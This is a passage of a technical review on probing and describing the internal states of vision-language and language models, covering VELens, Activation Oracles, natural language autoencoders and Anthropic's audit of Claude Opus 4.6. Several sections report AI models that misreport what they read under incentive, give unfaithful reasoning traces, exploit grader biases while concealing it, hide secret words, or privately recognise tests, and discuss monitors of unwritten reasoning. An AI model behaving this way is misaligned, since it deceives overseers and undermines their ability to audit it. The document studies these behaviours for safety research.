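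When the question comes after the image and so can't affect the visual tokens, we can test these failures by asking two questions about the same image. Suppose a model calls a blue banana yellow. We could place the banana beside a yellow cup and ask which object is blue. If the model chooses the banana but still answers "yellow" when asked for its colour, the same visual tokens must have encoded the banana's blue colour in a form that the model can use.

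The researchers also tried to correct the failures by adding the average difference between altered and ordinary pictures to the states at every position. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points with the best settings for each model, and a version using sparse autoencoder features raised it by up to 3.8 points. For InternVL2, the gain was largest at layer 3 and almost disappeared at the layer where "blue" usually overtakes "yellow". If strengthening the visual signal early corrects some answers, the strength of the encoding probably matters more than the distance measurements suggest.

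*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many VLMs give the same answer about a classic visual illusion even after researchers change the picture so that the correct answer is different. The models may encode the picture weakly, or they may repeat a memorised answer.

### Counting errors with VELens

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how common encoded-but-unused errors are in ordinary photographs. They used 6,074 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object, with a list of possible answers. Their probe, VELens, combines the logit lens with a small trained classifier:

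1. At each layer, rank the whole vocabulary for every visual token over the object.
2. Give each token a score equal to the share of competing words that rank below the correct one.
3. Average these scores over the object to get one number per layer.
4. Use a logistic regression on the numbers from all layers to decide whether the states contain evidence for the answer.

For our mug, the competing words would be the ten other colours on the list. If "red" ranks above eight of them at one token, that token scores 0.8. The score depends only on how "red" ranks against the other colours, so it can be high even if "red" is the five-hundredth word overall. VELens can therefore find evidence that someone reading only the top few words would miss.

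A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The best version measured the attention from the question's words to the object's region. VELens counts evidence as encoded only if both probes detect it. The combination had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. On attributes alone, VELens beat an ordinary linear classifier for both colour and shape. For LLaVA, the scores were 0.97 against 0.93 for colour and 0.91 against 0.83 for shape. For Qwen, the differences were only 0.02 and 0.01.

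When the models answered wrongly, the probes detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of cases for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen. At face value, these figures mean that most of the errors began after the model had encoded the evidence.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The probes make mistakes in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds on the true rate μ, the share of the model's errors in which its states contain enough evidence for the right answer. The probe detects this evidence in a share d of all these errors and doesn't detect it in the remaining share, q = 1 − d.

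The method then needs two altered versions of each photograph that leave the right answer unchanged. One makes the object harder to see, and the other makes it stand out. Let q₋ be the rate of non-detection on the harder pictures and d₊ the rate of detection on the easier ones. The theorem states that

1 − q / q₋ ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊.

It depends on an assumption called *probe dominance*, which has two parts. When a state lacks the evidence, the probe must fail to detect it at least as often as on the harder pictures. When a state contains the evidence, the probe must detect it at least as often as on the easier pictures.

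The evidence is missing in a share 1 − μ of the errors, and by assumption the probe returns "not detected" for at least a share q₋ of these. The total share of non-detections therefore satisfies q ≥ (1 − μ)q₋, and rearranging gives the lower bound. The same argument for detections gives d ≥ μd₊ and the upper bound.

Suppose a probe detects the evidence in 70 per cent of errors, so d = 0.70 and q = 0.30. After we blur the object, the probe fails to detect the evidence 80 per cent of the time. After we highlight the object, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Then

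1 − 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.625 and 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.778,

so between 62.5 and 77.8 per cent of the errors are encoded but unused. If blurring had raised the rate of non-detection only to 0.40, the lower bound would have been just 0.25.

In the actual study, the harder pictures had moderate noise over the object, and in the easier ones, everything except the object was blurred. The lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. Blurring the surroundings hardly raised LLaVA's detection rate, so its upper bound is not very informative.

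### Where the lower bound could fail

The lower bound depends on the first part of the assumption. Suppose a model has recognised a red fire hydrant in a photograph but encoded nothing about its colour. The probe may still detect "red" in the visual tokens, because hydrants are often red. Noise over the hydrant can hide what the object is and so remove this clue. The probe might then detect "red" less often on noisy pictures than on clean ones where the model has not encoded the colour, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires.

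In our example, suppose the probe always detects evidence that is present, but correctly detects none in only 50 per cent of cases where it is missing, instead of at least 80 per cent. Then 0.30 = 0.50(1 − μ), so the true rate is 40 per cent, well below the supposed lower bound of 62.5 per cent.

This may not happen often, since a clue that favours "red" should usually also help the model answer correctly, and the bounds concern only its errors. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result can depend on spurious cues. Applying the probe to the model's wrong answers would be a useful check. For example, a model might call a red traffic light green. If VELens finds evidence for green about as often as for red in such cases, finding evidence for red tells us little.

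Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The researchers reduced 61 colour terms to 11 and 20 shape terms to five, so that beige became white and octagonal became triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" therefore counts as wrong, although none of the five options fits. If its states give some support to both "round" and "triangular", VELens may record an encoded-but-unused error where the model hasn't misread anything. LLaVA was wrong on about 39 per cent of the questions, so having people check a sample of its errors would be worthwhile.

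The strongest support for VELens comes from an intervention. At every layer, the researchers multiplied the weight that text positions give to the object's tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled the attention. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others, but made about 5 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates suggests that VELens detects something relevant to the answer, although most errors with detected evidence remained. Applying the same change to a different part of the image would show how many corrections came from just disturbing the model.

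Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also report gains from directing a model towards evidence. Their method uses attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant regions and then highlights them. It improved accuracy for LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training.

The percentages from VELens apply to the colour, material and shape of single objects, so they don't measure how often a VLM encodes that our mug is left of the bowl and then answers "right". Veikherman and colleagues note that finding evidence for two objects doesn't establish the relation between them.

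### When the output already contains the answer

A probe has an advantage over the model it reads from, because researchers fit the probe to examples of the task. Suppose the model's output score for "blue" minus its score for "yellow" is always between −2 and 0 for blue bananas and between −6 and −4 for yellow ones. The model answers "yellow" every time, because the difference is never positive. But a probe could learn a cut-off at −3, which would separate the blue bananas from the yellow ones.

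A perfect probe at an earlier layer would then add nothing to what we could learn from the output scores. The model did use the information, since the blue in the picture raised the score for "blue" by several points. But its constant bias toward "yellow" was larger. Before concluding that a model's states contain more than its answers, we should *calibrate* the output, which means fitting a small correction to the output scores on separate examples.

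Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, compared a probe's accuracy with the model's own on questions about matching across two images. In the simplest task, the second image contained exact copies of four shapes from the first, and the model had to say which copy matched a marked shape. The shapes were either familiar or squiggles without names. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right squiggle 41 per cent of the time, while a probe at the answer position reached 64 per cent. After calibration, the probe was still 21.3 percentage points ahead for squiggles and 19.0 for familiar shapes. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the probe's lead after calibration was 6.0 points for squiggles and disappeared for familiar shapes.

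Readouts that used the shapes' locations matched the copies perfectly, but they did almost as well at the vision encoder's output because the shapes had identical pixels. They therefore mainly tested whether the images contained the answer. The probe at the answer position is a fairer comparison because it reads only a state that the model uses to answer.

On photographs, the answer-position probe had hardly any advantage over the model's own answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B matched parts of similar objects, its calibrated accuracy was 46.0 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for the probe. A readout from the visual tokens at the relevant locations did 16.3 points better than the probe. The visual tokens therefore contained information about the match that didn't reach the answer position, and the model was not failing to output an answer encoded there.

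For the exact copies, Zhang tested whether the model used what the probe had found. Removing the three directions the probe relied on, or making them two or four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Other edits at the same layer changed some answers, so the layer did influence the output. This is good evidence that the model didn't use those particular directions, though the information could also be present elsewhere in the state.

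Zhang then trained about 0.02 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's parameters, changing how 32 attention heads compare the two images. Accuracy at matching parts of similar objects rose from 43.0 to 71.2 per cent, and the model also improved on other matching tests. The visual tokens must already have contained enough information for these answers. But training improved the comparison itself, so the original model probably had not computed the right matches before giving wrong answers. The gains that Fu and colleagues got from fine-tuning the language model are limited as evidence in the same way.

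### Errors that start at the object

Some errors seem to begin in the visual states. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 3,500 questions, 500 for each of seven operations, such as selecting an object or resolving a spatial relation. At each layer, they replaced the relevant object's tokens with the average visual token and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

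When the task was to select an object, the replacement did more damage on questions the model had answered correctly. Gupta and colleagues infer that on the other questions, the model had failed to locate or encode the object. For relations that needed several steps, the replacement did more damage on questions the model had answered incorrectly, which suggests that the model had found the object but used that information badly. On a separate set of simpler spatial questions, failures were most closely associated with processing at the object's own positions.

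When a model answers wrongly, though, its states usually give the correct answer little support. Removing the object may then have less effect, even if the visual tokens encoded it well. A probe for the object on the same questions would help determine whether they did.

Probes sometimes find almost nothing. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, linear probes on most vision encoders barely outperformed probes trained on shuffled labels on two tasks, one about the symmetry of silhouettes and one about whether coloured parts connect. The encoders may plausibly lack this information, but the probes used the average of all the patch vectors, which can hide details. On another task, such probes recovered the full set of colour counts at most 3.5 per cent of the time, which the paper attributes to too little training data rather than missing information.

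### Wrong reports and unreported influences

A model can also give a wrong answer about something it has read correctly. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) asked VLMs to report a coordinate from a scene, sometimes with an incentive to report a shifted value. Two Qwen models read all 120 standard scenes correctly when asked a neutral question, and reported the true coordinate from the image when they had no incentive to shift it. With an incentive, the tested models sometimes gave the shifted value, on average 14 percentage points more often when they received the scene as text instead of an image.

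If the image comes before the instructions, an incentive in the instructions can't have changed the visual tokens. The model may have represented the true coordinate and still reported a different one, so a false answer isn't evidence that its internal states, even late ones, misrepresent the scene. Asking a neutral question about the same image is an easy way to check.

Visual states can also influence a model without producing any error about the picture. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a simple programming problem with two equally good solutions, one recursive (the function calls itself) and one using a loop. They added an image of a coloured symbol and told the models to look at it while solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion without an image, but chose it every time when shown a red heart.

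The idea of a heart alone didn't produce the effect. When the researchers replaced each image with a description, such as "an image of a yellow heart", the descriptions' effects correlated weakly at most with those of the images (−0.05 to 0.31). Ordinary photographs and images of random noise didn't push the models towards recursion either.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reflect these influences. When a symbol changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour, 71.5 per cent of its reasoning traces described the symbol as irrelevant. When a symbol had no effect on GPT-5.4, 74.7 per cent of its traces described the symbol as having influenced the solution. When the researchers inserted an image without mentioning it, GPT-5.4's traces never referred to the image, even when it changed the solution.

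The figure for Gemini is probably too high. Tartaglini and colleagues counted a symbol as influential if it changed the rate of recursion by at least 0.10, and Gemini chose recursion 40 per cent of the time without an image. With 20 samples per symbol, as in the main experiment, about half of all symbols with no effect would pass this threshold by chance. Some of the traces that describe a symbol as irrelevant may therefore be accurate. Chance can't explain the change from never to always in the other two models.

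In these cases, the visual tokens may represent a red heart accurately. Comparing them with the model's description of the picture would reveal no disagreement, and a content specification of just "red heart" would leave out the state's effect on the code. To find that effect, researchers have to vary the image or edit the visual states, then look at answers that aren't about the picture.

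## Trained describers and audits of working models

An auditor using a probe or a lens has to suspect an influence like that of the red heart before finding it, because a probe needs a chosen property and a lens needs a list of words. A *trained describer* is a language model that takes another model's internal state as input and writes sentences about it, so it could in principle report something nobody thought to look for. Nearly all the evidence on describers comes from states that language models produced while processing text, not from visual tokens.

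### Asking questions about a state

An *Activation Oracle* answers a researcher's questions about a state. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model under study and fine-tuned it for this task. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each state, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, its own state h_i at each placeholder becomes

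h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ v_i / ‖v_i‖,

where v_i is the state the question is about. The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h_i. If h_i = (3, 4) and v_i = (0, 2), for example, the new state is (3, 9). The oracle then writes an answer as a language model normally would.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, and in some it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In others, it predicted up to 20 tokens of text before or after the tokens whose states it had received. These prediction examples needed no human labels because the text already contained the answer.

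The main tests used models with known secrets. One set was 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle had never received states from fine-tuned models like these, and the prompts did not contain the word. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined internal states. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52.

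These are good tests because the answer is known and absent from the text. But an oracle that misses the secret word four times in five is more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. If we ask whether the mug is red, an oracle that has read only "mug" from the state may still answer "yes".

### Turning a state into text and back

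A *natural language autoencoder* describes a state without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. Its two parts both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* writes a description z of a state h, and the *reconstructor* estimates h from z alone.

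An untrained copy can't read a state from the middle of a model, so the researchers first gave both parts some examples. They ran the target model on snippets of text, had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained the two parts on the resulting pairs. Each step of the main training then went as follows:

1. Collect a batch of states h from the target model.
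2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions z of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a state, AR(z), and compute the error ‖h − AR(z)‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with low error.

A further penalty helps to keep the descriptions readable. The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained,

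FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average state. Always returning the average state gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

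The reconstructor also lets researchers edit a state by editing its description. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line contained "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with some related words, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own state. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. However, the researchers put the success rate at only about half.

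That edit might just have inserted the word "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain this way because the edit concerned the reward, not the answer. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the experiment could not be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

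### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the sentences true

A false detail may hardly affect the reconstruction. Suppose we had such an autoencoder for a VLM, and the squared distance of a state from the average state was typically 10. One number in the state is +0.45 when the mug is left of the bowl and −0.45 when it is right, and both arrangements are equally common. This number accounts for only about 0.2 of the 10. If a description got the arrangement backwards and everything else right, and the reconstructor produced exactly the state described, the squared error would be 0.9², or about 0.8. The FVE would still be 0.92, higher than the real autoencoders achieve.

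If the verbalizer always swapped left and right, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, because the two parts only have to agree with each other. The FVE would then be 1, even though every sentence about left and right would be false.

Training can even reward guessing. Suppose the verbalizer always states the arrangement and is right 70 per cent of the time. Because "left" is then only weak evidence, the best reconstructor returns 0.4 × 0.45 for that number. The average error is 0.2 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.168, lower than the 0.2 from leaving the arrangement out.

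In some early runs without the first training stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction, measured by FVE, kept improving. In the finished autoencoders, paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so there is little sign of a code hidden in the wording. These checks would not detect descriptions that consistently swap left and right, because a paraphrase or translation would preserve the swap.

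The finished verbalizers still made many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

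These checks compare the description with the text, so they have the same weakness as checking a lens's words against the photograph. A description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong, but the model could have been representing dogs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore does not call such a description false.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

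Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the autoencoders' descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one case, the descriptions included "Russian" before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

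This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a response still in its original language. They looked for such examples and found them. The descriptions had suggested a testable hypothesis, and evidence independent of the describer confirmed it.

The researchers took a similar approach when Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's output. They had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which estimates how much each sparse feature affects an answer, supported the same explanation.

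It is harder to check whether a model privately recognises that it is being tested, because nobody knows the right answer. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description for any of those tokens indicated awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

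Making the prompts more realistic did not raise the rate at which the descriptions indicated awareness in any of eleven evaluations, which supports the claim that the measure tracks something real. The absolute rates mean little, since checking more tokens would flag more transcripts. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did, so the method misses some suspicions that the model states openly.

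Finally, the researchers tested a case with a known answer, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers and to conceal this. Investigating agents that had natural language autoencoders could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of those biases. This may not matter to an auditor, but it matters for a claim about what a particular state represents, because the verbalizer could have supplied the explanation itself.

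### What the describer adds

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which first appeared in September 2025, before Activation Oracles. One was the question-answering method that Karvonen and colleagues later extended. In a typical test, they gave the target model a text about the United States and asked the verbalizer for the country's currency. For the baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question but no internal states.

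On average, the trained verbalizer scored 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the baseline, and 0.61 with Ministral 8B, where the baseline scored 0.68. The verbalizer must have extracted something from the states, since it had no other access to the text. But it could have extracted only "United States" and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge, so a correct answer is not evidence that the target model had inferred the currency. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from its own knowledge.

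The same thing could happen with pictures. If a VLM is given a picture of a blue banana and the describer reads only "banana" from its states, the describer might write "a yellow banana". We would then attribute the describer's error to the VLM.

A describer can also learn to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to conceal a word, then trained Activation Oracles on those models' states. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the concealed word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on models that concealed a different word recovered it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on models that concealed the same word did so only 35 per cent of the time.

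The concealed word could still be recovered from the states inside these oracles, so they failed at turning states into answers. A plausible reason is that the word left a trace in every training example, so it never helped the oracle choose between answers. If so, a describer trained on photographs from one kitchen might learn to ignore a red mug that is always on the table. Its failure to mention the mug would then be poor evidence that the states don't represent it.

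Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce invented content by using separate models to read the internal state and to answer questions about it. The first model reconstructs the original text from the state without being given a question. The second answers questions using only that reconstruction, which a person can inspect. The researchers also trained the first model to produce reconstructions that preserve the text's gist, details, names and numbers.

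This method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. On clinical summaries, it invented patients' names far less often. But with Llama 3.1 8B as both the source of the states and the reader, the share of reconstructions that consisted mostly of repeated phrases rose from under 1 per cent before the preference training to 28 per cent after four rounds of it.

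The training rewards text that matches the target model's input. This helps reduce invented details, but it also pushes the describer towards describing the input even when the target model's internal state misrepresents it.

### Describing visual tokens

Nobody appears to have published a test of an Activation Oracle or a natural language autoencoder on visual tokens. The closest work is by Feucht and colleagues, who built a lens from a model's own attention heads. The lens isn't a trained describer, and it returns single words. They conclude that the vision encoder supplies the language model with linguistic information from the start. That conclusion and LatentLens's matches between visual tokens and words in captions suggest that a describer trained on text might work on some visual tokens.

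A first experiment would be fairly easy because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for several open models, including Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which also accept images. Someone could run one of these autoencoders on the visual tokens over our mug and first check the FVE. A low value would mean that the descriptions miss most of what distinguishes these states. All the problems above would remain even if the value were high.

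An autoencoder could also describe the difference between two photographs. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with words in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined states as in "king − man + woman" and gave the result to the released verbalizers. At the most informative position, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions contained the expected word, here "queen", and almost none contained the subtracted word. If we subtracted the state over our red mug from the state over a blue one, the description should contain "blue" and not "red". General knowledge about mugs would be less help in guessing the answer.

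An Activation Oracle trained specifically for images would need questions with known answers, and the obvious source is labels for the photographs. If the VLM's states systematically reversed left and right, an oracle trained on those labels would learn to undo the reversal, as a probe would. An autoencoder's main training uses no labels, but its first stage needs example descriptions, and a model that wrote them with access to the photographs would introduce the same bias. The most useful test would again be on photographs that the VLM gets wrong, and the baseline should be a second model that is given the photograph but not the states.

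### Audits of vision models

Vision audits have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a model relies on something irrelevant to its task. For example, in a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues photographed the same benign moles with and without surgical marker ink on the surrounding skin, and gave the pictures to a market-approved melanoma classifier. It correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the moles as benign without the ink, but only 45.8 per cent with it.

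This established, without access to the network's internal states, that the ink affected the diagnosis, but it did not show how. The network may have represented both the ink and the mole correctly and treated ink as a sign of melanoma, perhaps because doctors tend to mark suspicious moles. Or the ink may have made it misrepresent the mole.

SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, looks for such cues inside the model. It maps each component of a vision model into the embedding space of a model such as CLIP, based on the images that activate the component, so that an auditor can search for components by typing a phrase. Dreyer and colleagues compared melanoma classifiers with the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to judge a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. They also found components tied to spurious correlations. The ABCDE rule is a standard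 for what a classifier should use and doesn't establish what a particular classifier does use, so a component that seems to match "irregular border" still needs the tests that any feature label needs.

A group in Saarbrücken has instead built the concepts into the model. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's patch vectors, after smoothing them so that similar patches had similar vectors. They named each feature after the phrase whose CLIP vector was closest to its direction, then used overlaps between features to improve the names. Feature i counts as a more general "parent" of feature j if

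C_ij = (activation of j on patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j)

is above a threshold. Suppose "mug" is active on four patches with strengths 3, 3, 2 and 2, and "drinking vessel" is active on the first three. Then C is 8/10, which would probably make "drinking vessel" a parent of "mug". Because the method compares patches rather than whole images, "table" doesn't become a parent of "mug" just because mugs are usually on tables.

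The researchers tested whether the concepts are consistent, correctly located and well named. They compared the concepts with datasets in which people had marked objects and their parts, and had five people rate each of about 1,000 features. On a measure of consistency that needs no annotations, CFM scored 0.465, compared with about 0.30 for earlier methods. CFM also performed about as well as the original CLIP model at captioning images.

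None of these tests shows that CFM would detect a classifier that relied on ink. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a November press release, describes a model that correctly identifies a malignant mole, but only to illustrate why explanations matter. A more direct test would train a classifier on pictures in which every malignant mole has ink beside it, then check whether the explanations give ink as a reason.

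CFM has an advantage over describing a finished model. When a classifier receives only the named concepts, its decisions must depend on them, so there is less doubt that it uses what the explanation lists. But the names could still be wrong, and the explanation applies to the new classifier, which works from smoothed and simplified vectors, not to a VLM that uses the original CLIP encoder.

### Monitors in production

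Developers now use trained describers outside research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only its written reasoning may miss more.

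The amount of text that natural language autoencoders must generate limits how widely a developer can use them. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, each description takes about 500 tokens, and describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. At 500 tokens each, descriptions of all 256 visual tokens of our photograph at a single layer would take about 128,000 tokens.

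Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
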